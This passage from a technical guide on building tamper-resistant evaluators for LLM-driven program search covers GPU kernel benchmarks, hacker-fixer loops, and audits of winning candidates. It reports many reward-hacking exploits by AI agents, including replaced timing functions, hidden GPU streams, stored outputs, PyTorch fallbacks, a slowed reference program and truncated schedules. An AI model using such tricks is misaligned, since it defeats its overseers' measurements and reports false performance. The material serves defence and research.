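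| Data left in the cache by the previous run | Overwrite 256 MB of memory before each timed run | Clear the cache between timed runs |
| One candidate affecting the next | Run each submission in its own process | Run each operator in its own process |
| An output that doesn't exist yet | Accept only ordinary, fully computed tensors | Accept only ordinary, fully computed tensors |
| Changed timing functions | Compare the functions' memory addresses before and after the run | Reject runs in which the timing or profiling code is no longer reliable |
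| Work outside the timed stream | Forbid extra streams | Restrict submissions that use several streams |

These defences have gaps. A copied input sits at a new address but contains the same numbers, so a candidate could still recognize it by its contents. Lin and colleagues rely on a language model to catch this by reviewing the code. The second test in CANN Bench would expose many stored answers, but the default leaderboard process doesn't run it.

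Running each candidate in its own process protects the next candidate's measurement, but it doesn't fully separate a candidate from its own timing and scoring. In SOL-ExecBench, the timing functions still run where the current candidate can reach them, so Lin and colleagues have to check whether the functions have changed. They also send the correct outputs to the candidate's process. A stricter harness would keep those outputs elsewhere and compare them with the candidate's outputs after it has returned them.

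Clearing the cache changes which candidates do well, even when none of them cheats. If a kernel runs 50 times on the same data, that data may already be in the cache from the second run onwards. In real use, whether the data is cached depends on what ran just before. The designer should choose the cache's starting state to match that use, as with any other setting that affects the ranking.

Lin and colleagues tested their defences by having AI agents optimize every task. Their checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common faults were:

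| Fault | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |

Interfering with the clock was common even in this harness, where replaced timing functions and hidden streams together account for 5.8% of submissions. These figures include only what the checks caught, so the true share could be higher.

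One of the hidden-stream cases could easily have been an honest mistake. The candidate used a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU operations so the program can replay them with less overhead. The kernel ran in a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty. During the first pass, the kernel wrote the right answer to the output memory. Every later replay did nothing and finished almost instantly, but the answer was still there. A harness that clears the output before each timed run and checks it afterwards would catch this, whether or not it was deliberate.

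### Times that are too good

Physical limits provide another check. A GPU can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. If a task needs W calculations and has to move D bytes, its runtime can't be shorter than the larger of

W / (calculations per second) and D / (bytes per second).

Lin and colleagues calculate this minimum for every task and call it the speed-of-light bound. For one task that combines a matrix multiplication with an addition, the bound is 0.06 milliseconds. If a candidate appears faster than the bound, Lin and colleagues review both the bound and the candidate. Gao and colleagues do the same with a similar limit for Huawei's processors.

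This check can expose timing faults that nobody has thought of, but only large ones. If a kernel takes four times the minimum time and a fault halves its recorded time, the result is still twice the minimum, so the check misses the fault.

Checking results against a bound can also flag a legitimate optimization. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero outside its diagonal. The reference program performs the full multiplication, including the zeros. A kernel from CUDA-L1 scaled each row directly and ran 64 times faster. Lin and colleagues calculate their bounds from tensor shapes, not values, so they acknowledge that a bound can miss this kind of simplification. A result below the bound therefore needs review before it is rejected.

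A large speedup is just as ambiguous. Whenever the reward jumps, Li and colleagues have a second language model inspect the code, along with the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. They also cap how much a single high reward can influence training. This limits the damage from a false result but also reduces the reward for a real breakthrough like the 64-fold one.

### Testing a kernel inside a real system

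*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 tasks drawn from changes developers made to the kernels of widely used AI software. Each generated kernel replaces the original in that software. The harness then runs the developers' own tests and, where possible, measures a complete language model's accuracy and response speed.

Huang and colleagues argue that these results are hard to improve without making the system better. Hiding work in another stream gains little if the language model has to wait for the result before it can continue, and returning old outputs is likely to make its answers worse.

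The tests also caught failures that involved no cheating. Across five language models, an average of 43% of generated kernels passed all the developers' tests, and fewer than half of those kept the model's accuracy. Only 19% of the tasks met every requirement, including a speed of at least 98% of the original.

This kind of test is too coarse to guide a search for small gains. If a kernel accounts for 2% of the response time, doubling the kernel's speed reduces the total time by only 1%, about as much as the measurements varied between repeated runs. Each test also has to load and run a whole language model. A designer could use isolated kernel tests during the search and then test the best candidates in the complete system.

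### Why lists of forbidden words fail

A ban on certain words in the candidate's code is easy to set up. Baronio and colleagues' model wrote kernels that didn't work but fell back on PyTorch, the library they were supposed to replace, so the programs still gave correct answers and earned a reward. The researchers then gave zero reward to any kernel that contained "try" or "except", which Python uses for error handling, or "pass", which marks an empty block.

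Ordinary programs use these words for good reasons. If the check searches all of a program's text, it would reject a program for a comment that describes a "two-pass" algorithm. It also misses programs that do the same thing in other words. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chose between its own kernel and PyTorch with a simple condition that was always true, so it always chose PyTorch.

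A program can also use forbidden words that don't appear in its source, as with the assembled file paths in the load-balancing task. Lin and colleagues saw submissions that stored machine code as ordinary text and loaded it while running, so a review of the source couldn't show what that code did. Gao and colleagues leave such cases to human reviewers.

Tehrani and colleagues analyse a program's structure instead of its words. Their tool starts at the program's entry point and follows every name the code refers to until it finds no new ones. If none of those names belongs to a custom kernel, the program gets zero reward. This catches a kernel that the program defines but never mentions again. It doesn't catch the condition that is always true, because the program still refers to the unused kernel. It also misses a program that computes the result in PyTorch and then runs a custom kernel that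 only copies it.

For these cases, Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge, with a list of known tricks and a category for unknown ones. The model they train is also based on GPT-5, so it may have the same blind spots as the judge. Gao and colleagues instead require evidence that the candidate's own kernel ran on the processor. This rules out kernels that never run, but kernels that run and only copy a result need another check.

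Code analysis is useful for enforcing rules about how a candidate may solve the task, such as a ban on calling PyTorch. It protects the clock and the score poorly, because it has to cover every way of reaching them. Running the timing and scoring in a separate process blocks that access however the candidate's code is written.

### What the defences cost

Some defences make every evaluation slower. Li and colleagues measure each candidate for 30 minutes on a GPU that runs nothing else. Testing one candidate for each of KernelBench's 250 tasks therefore takes 125 GPU-hours. They repeat the measurement on a second GPU if the speedup exceeds 3x or is more than twice the previous best, and accept the speedup only if the two results differ by less than 10%.

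Most of this effort reduces random noise. It does little against a timing fault, because a kernel that runs its work in another stream, where the clock misses it, does so on both GPUs and in every run. Waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the clock fixes that fault with much less computation. A designer with limited computing time should first repair faults that repeat exactly, then decide how much precision the search needs.

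Reusing old results can free up time for some of the slower checks. Tehrani and colleagues store every evaluation and look it up when the model writes the same program again, even if the comments or formatting differ. Over three weeks, about 16% of evaluations were repeats, and reusing their stored results saved 227.6 hours. But a stored time may be low by chance, so the harness should measure the leading candidates again. It should also discard stored results after any change to the evaluator, since an old score may come from a fault that the designer has fixed.

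Other defences rule out legitimate optimizations. Lin and colleagues forbid extra streams, although the programs that candidates are compared with can use some methods this rules out. They consider the loss acceptable because kernels for large language models usually gain little from several streams. That reasoning may not hold for tasks with many small, independent calculations. Gao and colleagues restrict streams because they can't yet track them reliably across software versions.

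Lin and colleagues also require candidates to use PyTorch's memory management, which may keep memory reserved after a program has released it. This can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that use more than half of the GPU's memory. A search under this rule would tend to favour kernels that suit PyTorch's memory management, even if users have no such preference.

The rule on precision needs the most judgement. Calculating with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones is often much faster, and some tasks don't need the extra digits. Lin and colleagues allow the lower precision if the input and output keep the required format and the result stays within a tight tolerance. The tolerance determines whether a fast, less precise kernel counts as an optimization or an exploit, so the designer should base it on how much error the user can accept.

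## Testing the evaluator before the search starts

A designer can find many evaluator faults before the search starts by running the harness on a few probe candidates, which are simple programs with known correct scores. The formula for the effective objective gives the score each probe should get. Writing these predictions down before the run makes it harder to explain away a strange score afterward.

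The table uses the formula's symbols: κ and M for the time and memory limits, and F for the failure scores.

| Probe | Expected result | What a surprise means |
|---|---|---|
| Exits at once without an answer | F_wrong | The harness counts a quick exit as a quick success, or doing nothing is the right answer on some instances |
| Crashes at once | F_crash, logged as a crash | The harness reads only the clock, or records crashes as timeouts |
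| Starts a second process, and neither ever stops | F_time after κ seconds, with no process left running | Nothing enforces the limit, or the kill signal reaches only one process |
| Uses more memory than M | F_memory, logged as out of memory | The harness counts the wrong kind of memory, or can't tell this failure from a crash |
| Returns the known right answer | The best possible score | The score rewards something other than the stated objective, or the check rejects valid answers |
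| Returns a malformed answer, such as a list that is too short | F_wrong | The check is incomplete, or the scoring code ignores its result |
| Trusted baseline, run before all the other probes and again after them | Two scores that differ only by normal noise | A probe left something behind, or the machine is too noisy |

If nobody knows the best answer to a real instance, the test can use a tiny one. The delivery company could use a region with one van and six addresses and find the shortest of the 720 possible routes by trying them all.

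*CFAgentBench* (2026), a construction finance benchmark, used two of these probes before testing any model. Replaying the correct actions succeeded in all five attempts, and a program that did nothing scored zero on all forty tasks.

An agent that does nothing can also score well. τ-bench tests agents that serve airline and retail customers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. Some customers ask for refunds on tickets that don't allow them, and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. The harness mainly checked the database, so on these tasks an agent that never read the request could score as well as one that refused it. Designers of such tasks can add a check for the refusal or report the do-nothing score next to every result.

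A malformed test answer has to go through the whole harness, including both the validity check and the scoring code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to summarize a chapter, read it, and stopped without writing anything. The harness's check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring code still gave it full marks.

A good way to produce malformed answers is to deliberately damage correct ones. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks this way, using 780 damaged outputs that included some with scaled values, added noise, shuffled rows or missing ends. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when invalid numbers replaced the locations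 of the optimum. A much more expensive test, in which a language-model agent tried to trick the graders, finished on four of the five faulty ones and missed the faults in all four.

The damaged answers used to test an evaluator should include some with false supporting data. In the task about broadcasting data between cloud regions, the evaluator calculated costs from network data in the candidate's own submission. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports that a plan could deliver all the data while the evaluator calculated only a fraction of its true cost. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost, so only a comparison with the original network revealed the fault.

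Running the baseline again at the end shows whether other candidates left anything behind. Wendler and colleagues describe a tool that took 10 seconds longer to start on some machines because of files in a user's home directory, which its developers didn't know about. They also found a start script in a software-verification competition that killed all processes with the names of certain solvers. Such a script does no harm when one candidate runs alone, but it could stop other candidates running in parallel, so the probes should run in parallel if the search will.

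### When the right answer loses

The signal-processing task described earlier fails the right-answer probe, because the exact clean signal scores only 0.727. Farahbakhsh and colleagues published the best scores of five search systems after adding the missing length check. These range from 0.7286 to 0.7948, so a system that recovered the signal perfectly would have ranked below all five.

The researchers kept this metric so that their results could be compared with earlier ones. That was reasonable, because a new metric would make old results harder to use, and readers might suspect that it favoured the new system. But keeping the old metric had little benefit here, because the missing length check had already forced the researchers to rerun all four competing systems. They could have also scored every output on a second measure, such as its average distance from the clean signal. Publishing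 both would have preserved the comparison and shown which system recovered the signal best.

A designer starting a new search has no earlier results to protect and should repair the metric. Anyone who must keep an inherited metric can publish the score of the correct answer alongside the results, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues did. Readers then know that a rise in score from 0.75 to 0.79 is not evidence of better recovery.

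### Tools that enforce the limits

Existing tools can enforce many of the time and memory limits that the probes test. For example, runsolver, mentioned earlier as a way to stop runs at the time limit, can also enforce a memory limit. It dates from a 2005 solver competition and, according to *Controlling a Solver Execution with the runsolver Tool*, addressed the difficulty of measuring solvers that use several processes. OptiLog's documentation page *Execution Constraints* explains that runsolver checks the limits at intervals, which may slow the candidate slightly. A short memory peak could fall between two checks, so a probe that exceeds the limit for only a few milliseconds is worth adding.

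runsolver doesn't check answers. GenericWrapper4AC, which Eggensperger and colleagues wrote to prevent the faults they had seen, puts a standard interface around it. It receives the parameter setting, instance, seed and limits from the tuner, runs the solver under runsolver, and returns the result in a fixed format. It can also write temporary files to the local disk and keep them after a crash so that somebody can investigate.

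The user still has to write the code that builds the solver's command line and reads its output. For SAT solvers, GenericWrapper4AC already includes the code that reads the output. It looks for the words "SATISFIABLE" or "UNSATISFIABLE" and can check a satisfying assignment with the SAT competition's tool. For other problems, the user has to supply the check. If several tuners use the same wrapper, a fault in it affects them all, so comparisons between them are fairer, but the scores can still be wrong.

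Wendler and colleagues now recommend Linux control groups, which their tool BenchExec uses to limit and kill all of a candidate's processes together. The SAT competition, among others, uses BenchExec. But in the article that introduced the tool's methods, Wendler and colleagues excluded work on graphics processors and assumed that candidates don't deliberately interfere with the measurement. A search in which a language model writes the candidates can't rely on that assumption, so it also needs a scorer that the candidates can't reach.

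### Hackers, fixers and solvers

Probes only test for faults that the designer has thought of. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the search for other faults with three language-model agents:

1. The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. If it fails three times, the loop ends.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits a copy of the evaluator to block it.
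3. The solver does the task honestly under the edited evaluator. If its solution fails, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again.

The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which helps a weak model find faults that a stronger model might find without seeing the code. Fixers also share repairs between tasks that use the same evaluation code.

In a case study on KernelBench, the benchmark for fast GPU programs, Gemini 3 Flash played both hacker and fixer on 100 tasks. Zhong and colleagues then tested the resulting evaluator on one task, matrix multiplication, with two stronger models. In some attacks, the models followed descriptions of 15 published exploits, most of which took advantage of faults in timing or output checks. In others, they had to find their own exploits.

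An attack succeeded if the evaluator reported a speedup of at least 12 times. The threshold was 12 rather than 10 because a few kernels with speedups between those values used lower precision in a way that might be legitimate. An honest kernel passed if the evaluator reported at least half the speed of the reference program. Each cell gives the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then for Claude Opus 4.7.

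| Evaluator | Attacks with hints that succeeded | Attacks without hints that succeeded | Honest kernels that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% / 44% | 76% / 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Round 5, unmodified | 5% / 15% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Round 5, strict checks relaxed | 41% / 15% | 61% / 2% | 98% / 92% |
| Final round, unmodified | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Final round, strict checks relaxed | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 92% |

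The loop's final evaluator blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest kernel. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had checked that honest code still passed by running KernelBench's reference program instead of a solver agent. The reference never calls the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so it kept passing after a repair broke that function. They later showed the fixer a rejected honest kernel and told it to relax the evaluator as little as possible. The evaluator then accepted nearly all honest kernels and still blocked the attacks.

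Round 5 shows that a low attack success rate is weak evidence of a secure evaluator if honest solutions fail too. None of Gemini's attacks without hints succeeded while the evaluator was rejecting all honest kernels, but 61% succeeded once the strict checks were relaxed.

The right-answer probe should also include several correct solutions with different designs, since an evaluator that accepts one may reject another. In round 11, before any relaxation, 94% of Gemini's honest kernels passed but only 22% of Claude's, because the two models tend to write kernels in different ways.

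The zeros in the last row are encouraging for a benchmark, but they are weaker evidence that the evaluator would withstand a search. A kernel with a false threefold speedup counted as a failed attack, although a search would keep it. The attackers also received no scores, and Zhong and colleagues tested the same kernels against each version of the evaluator. A search receives a score for every candidate and can adapt to it.

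*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested attackers with more information. The study first moved the evaluator into a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task asks for, then ran a hacker-fixer loop with a fairly weak model. Each repair had to pass a review. The repaired evaluator also had to accept a stored collection of honest solutions, and a solver had to be able to complete the task from scratch. The table shows attacks by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench.

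| Evaluator | Successful attacks without access to its code | Successful attacks with its code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The sandbox alone more than halved the success rate of attackers who couldn't see the evaluator's code, but hardly affected those who could. A search usually has no access to the code, but thousands of scores may reveal something about it. Repeating the loop also helped. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 attacks per task and made a single repair with the same safeguards, 83.3% of attacks made with access to the code still succeeded.

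Repairs can exclude valid solutions even when a solver agent checks the repairs. In Zhong and colleagues' own test on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop reduced the success rate of attacks made without hints from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging logistic regression, for example, the fixer required the program's gradients to match a reference. This blocked programs that falsely reported success, but also honest attempts that added regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting. Such a repair would shape the result of a search, so the designer should review it like any other harness setting.

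Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their experiments cost about $5,000 in model calls, and the main KernelBench experiments also took about 48 hours on eight GPUs. The method also can't repair some tasks. One requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

### Audits of coding environments

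Environments for training coding models have a similar problem, because their tests decide which programs earn a reward. Rajan studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with a bug report, tests and a known correct fix. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the correct fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any patch behaved differently from the correct fix.

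| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the correct fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the correct fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker, so a low rate with a weak model is little evidence that the tests will hold up against a stronger one. The last column is the safer estimate of real errors, because two valid fixes can differ on cases that the bug report doesn't mention.

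Comparing patches with the correct fix also prevented false alarms. Without this comparison, the first rate would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks every passing "attack" was the correct fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the fix, 31% of its passing patches matched it.

Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and entered public training data. Language models judged 6.9% of 873 patches in one set to be wrong, and 5.4% of 485 in another. The models reviewed only patches that behaved differently from the correct fix on a case in the bug report. No person checked these judgments. Two other model reviews of the first set produced rates between 6.4% and 10.5%.

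Repairing the tests was harder than finding their faults. A language model wrote new tests to block the attacks, but 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. A second model judged whether each test worked, but 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong. In one run, it reported seven tasks as repaired when only one was. A designer who adds a check should therefore run it on both the right answer and the exploit it is meant to block.

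### What these tests miss

Even if an evaluator passes every test, its limits can still shape the solutions that the search finds. For example, the delivery company's harness may enforce its ten-second limit perfectly and still exclude a better planner that needs forty seconds.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes a similar case in Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The harness played 100 rounds in a row against each opponent and let programs store information between rounds. An agent wrote a program that tried two strategies in the early rounds and then kept the one that won more often. The paper calls this a loophole, but the program is legal and wins its games, so it is closer to a shaped solution. A probe can't expose it because the harness isn't faulty. The designer has to change the setting, for example by clearing stored information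 after each round, and see whether the ranking changes.

Some faults appear only under a stronger or longer search. In one KernelBench task, two attacks by hackers who could read the evaluator's code raised the score by slowing down the reference program, because the score is the reference's running time divided by the candidate's. Without access to the code, no attacker found this trick in 49 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the success rate could still be up to about 6% per attempt, at 95% confidence. A search with thousands of candidates could easily find a much rarer exploit.

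*Avalon-M1* (2026) illustrates how many faults can remain after an initial audit. Its developers checked their training environments before the run but still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it. Some environments revealed the names of hidden tests or contained the correct answer in their version history. The count doesn't show how many of these faults only a strong model could have found. One collection lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed, which a right-answer probe would have shown on the first day. Whenever a new fault turns up, the designer can add a probe for it and rerun all the probes after every change to the harness.

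## Auditing what the search found

Probe candidates can't show how the limits and instances will shape the result, so the designer also has to audit the search and its winner. The audit starts during the search because some of the evidence is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Counting outcomes during the run

The harness should log each run's outcome, runtime and peak memory. Suppose the delivery company has raised its time limit to 60 seconds per region and compares the early rounds of a search with the late ones.

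| Outcome | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in under 54 seconds | 61% | 38% |
| Correct, in 54 to 60 seconds | 4% | 41% |
| Timed out | 22% | 15% |
| Out of memory | 3% | 2% |
| Crashed | 9% | 1% |
| Wrong | 1% | 3% |

The drop in crashes is what selection should produce. The second row is a concern because the share of correct runs that finished in the last six seconds rose from 6% to 52%, so the leading planners have adapted to the time limit. That may be harmless, since a planner that improves its routes until time is nearly up will always finish in those seconds. But its rank could change under a different time limit.

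Plotting the runtimes helps explain such a cluster. A sharp spike just below 60 seconds with few timeouts suggests planners that track elapsed time and stop before the limit. An even spread up to the limit with many timeouts probably means that the limit is cutting off planners that need a little longer. Peak memory is worth plotting too, because a cluster just under the memory limit can mean that candidates size their tables to fit. The rise in wrong answers is small, but someone should look at a few of them, since the search may be approaching the edge of what the check accepts.

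Eggensperger and colleagues list other signs that an experiment has gone wrong. A machine that is unexpectedly loaded, or that keeps moving memory to disk, may point to a faulty script. They also advise investigating any run whose elapsed time far exceeds its processor time. A planner that uses one core for 10 seconds but takes 45 seconds to finish has spent most of its time waiting, perhaps for an overloaded file system. The remaining signs are many crashes and widely varying results from searches that differ only in their random seed.

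A large spread can come from luck or from mixed instances, but it can also mean that a few searches have found a fault in the evaluator. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks. On transaction scheduling, one method, AdaEvolve, had an expected best score of 4,766 with a single search and 21,277 with 40. Two of the 40 searches found programs that scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. A designer would have had a 5% chance of seeing this exploit with one search and about a 15% chance with three.

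Another method's best program scored 4,973, only 13% above the best score of the one method that scheduled everything. The program left out about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and scheduled the other two workloads in full. A score like that doesn't stand out in a plot, so only checking the output will reveal the fault.

### Scoring the finalists under other limits

In a limit sweep, the designer rescores the same candidates under several values of one limit. The candidates should include the finalists and a baseline, such as the company's current planner. In this invented example, the score is how much longer a planner's routes are than the best known routes, so lower is better.

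| Time limit | Winner of the search | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 9% | 4% |
| 60 seconds | 2% | 3% |
| 240 seconds | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The winner leads only near the 60 seconds used in the search. If the gap between the two planners changes evenly with each doubling of the time, the winner leads from about 53 to 136 seconds. Runs at 45, 90 and 120 seconds would test that estimate.

The winner is a shaped solution, and nothing in this table suggests an exploit. It is the better planner if dispatchers always wait one minute, but for overnight planning it is worse than the company's existing planner, even though the score improved by a third.

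The sweep should include several finalists, because the candidate in fifth place at 60 seconds may be the best at 240. The designer can sweep the memory limit, the number of processor cores and the failure penalty in the same way. Varying the penalty needs no new runs.

*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) sets out guidelines from COSEAL, a research network on algorithm selection and configuration. The guidelines recommend tuning a baseline as much as the new method and reporting performance at several points in time, so that a reader who can run an algorithm for only an hour can pick the one that is best after an hour rather than after seven days.

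### New instances, new seeds and another machine

The next test uses the held-out instances. Suppose the winner produces shorter routes than the baseline in 15 of 20 held-out regions and longer ones in the other five. A sign test asks how often a result at least this lopsided would occur if each planner were equally likely to win each region. The probability of 15 or more wins is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.021

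where each number in brackets is the number of ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 wins. Counting equally lopsided results in the baseline's favour doubles this to a two-sided p of about 0.04.

The test counts wins and ignores their size, so a planner could pass after winning 15 regions by a few metres and losing five by many kilometres. It also assumes that the regions are independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks if the 20 regions come from four cities. Running each region with ten random seeds doesn't produce 200 independent results either, so the designer should average over the seeds and count each region once.

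Choosing among many finalists weakens the result further. Suppose ten finalists are exactly as good as the baseline. Each has a 2.1% chance of winning 15 or more regions, so if their results were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of them did. With 50 finalists, the chance would be 65%. Finalists tested on the same regions tend to win and lose together, which usually makes these chances smaller, but they remain well above 2.1%.

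Choosing the finalist on a separate validation set avoids this problem. If the designer has to test all ten, a common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. The usual 0.05 becomes 0.005, and a finalist needs 17 wins out of 20 to pass.

Eimer and colleagues warn about the same problem with subsets of the data. Testing 20 subsets at the 5% level should produce about one "significant" result by chance. They advise choosing the test before seeing any results and reporting the exact p-value. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) go further and recommend avoiding p-value tests, partly because people often misread them. A designer can satisfy both by reporting the win rate with its uncertainty. For 15 wins out of 20, the rate is 75%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. The interval shows more clearly than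 the p-value how uncertain a result from only 20 regions is.

Held-out tests catch failures in practice. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a collection of 121 recorded searches by four systems on 16 tasks. Ten of the tasks came from programming contests, where the search has access to a public score but a private set of tests decides the result. The researchers scored 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. In nine, the last program had a lower private score than the first, although the public score had risen.

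Six of those drops were at most 69 rating points, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. The results also depended on the combination of system and problem. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

The designer should repeat the comparison on the kind of machine that will run the winner, because tuned SAT solvers ranked differently on Amazon's cloud than on a university cluster.

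### Checking outputs with independently written code

An evaluator can't detect problems it doesn't check for. A second checker helps only if its author writes it from the task description and the original data, without copying the first checker's code.

According to Oved and colleagues, the check in the transaction-scheduling task tested whether the returned list was a permutation of the transaction numbers it contained. A list with a single transaction passes, because it is a permutation of itself. Someone told to confirm that the schedule contains all 100 transactions would compare the list with all 100 numbers and reject the short list.

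The designer should run the new checker on the training outputs before opening the held-out set. If the checker rejects the winner only after the final test, the designer has already seen the held-out results and needs new instances to test the replacement.

An audit needs to cover more than the winner. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* describes a search in which the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit. It also describes a way to audit a whole search. The auditor goes through the candidates in the order the search produced them and reruns one only if its reported score is higher than the best score that has passed the check so far. This took about six reruns per search instead of 200.

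The audit reduced the main result on that task, AdaEvolve's lead over independent sampling, from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. In independent sampling, the model writes programs without seeing earlier ones. None of the reruns would have been necessary if the harness had stored one extra number for each candidate, the share of transactions that candidate scheduled.

### A second agent as reviewer

A language model can also review candidates by reading their code. Ishibashi and colleagues built this step into Vesper, the search system from the earlier circle-packing experiment. Candidates that the reviewer flags as exploits can't become parents. In that experiment, the reviewer flagged up to 16.6% of the stronger model's candidates and none of the weaker model's. Without review, the stronger model's scores exceeded 10¹⁰.

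They conclude that review improved the stronger model's results, but their own table doesn't support this. It gives the best valid score from two runs in each condition, where higher is better:

| Model | Could agents consult earlier attempts? | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
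| Weaker | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The best valid score was never higher with review than without it. For the runs without review, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 and took the best of the rest. No valid score can be above 3, because the 26 circles have a total area of at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π, and the sum of the radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. This check removed the impossible scores with almost no computation, but it would not have caught a false score of 2.65.

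Review changed what the system reported, since the highest score from the reviewed runs was a real packing. But it used part of a fixed budget, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with review than without. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the weaker model's lower scores to this overhead. That explanation is doubtful, because review reduced the weaker model's candidate count by only 3% to 8%, while the stronger model had a larger reduction and still reached 2.63599 in one condition. With two runs per condition, the differences may be chance.

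The task was also a poor test of whether review helps, because the unreviewed searches already came close to the best known packing and left almost no room for improvement. Review may be worthwhile where false scores look plausible and no simple bound exists, but this experiment can't show that.

### Reading the winner and taking it apart

The last part of the audit is to read the winning program, looking first for numbers that match a harness setting, such as a constant just below the time limit or a table sized for the largest test instance. Fixed random seeds, file paths and rules that apply to only one instance are also suspicious.

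Suppose the company's winning planner uses a cooling schedule that ends after 55 seconds. Early on, the planner accepts some changes that lengthen the route, so that it doesn't get stuck, and it accepts fewer of them as time passes. This explains the results of the sweep, because a 30-second limit stops the planner while it is still accepting such changes, and after 55 seconds it has little left to do.

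To find out which parts matter, the designer removes or changes one at a time and scores the program again.

| Version of the winner | 60 seconds | 240 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| As found | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Without the step that groups nearby addresses | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Without the cooling schedule | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| With the schedule stretched to fit the limit | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Grouping the addresses seems to do nothing, but another part may be doing the same job, so the designer should also try removing parts in pairs. The cooling schedule accounts for the lead at 60 seconds. Stretching the schedule produces a planner that also beats the baseline's 1.2% at 240 seconds, so the audit has improved the planner as well as explained its lead. The stretched version is a new candidate chosen after looking at scores, so it needs its own held-out test.

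Evolved programs often contain parts that contribute little. In the median EvoTrace search, about 30% of the lines the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the program's ancestry. Pelleriti and colleagues describe an edit that deleted a program's whole final phase, after which the score rose. The edit also changed several constants, so it doesn't show what the deletion did by itself. An audit should therefore change one thing at a time.

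Much of a search's late progress can come from tuning numerical constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of searches, kept their structure and used a standard optimizer to tune their constants, typically six per program, in 24 evaluations. This improved 22 of the programs. They compared 15 tuned programs with the best that the original search found, and 13 matched or beat it. The largest gain came on a problem about placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The search scored 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

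The result means that a designer can often stop the search earlier and tune the constants directly. It doesn't show that the search was useless, because these programs already contained ideas from its first part. The result also shows why the baseline should get the same 24 evaluations. Otherwise a new program may appear to contain a better idea when it only has better constants.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs were repeatable. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, they gave a model the prompt that had produced it ten more times. The typical new program ran correctly and reached 76% of the original score, but the new programs were almost never identical to the original. The winning program is therefore a lucky sample from a range of similar programs, and describing the idea behind it may be more useful than explaining every line.

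### Problem set-up and noisy scores

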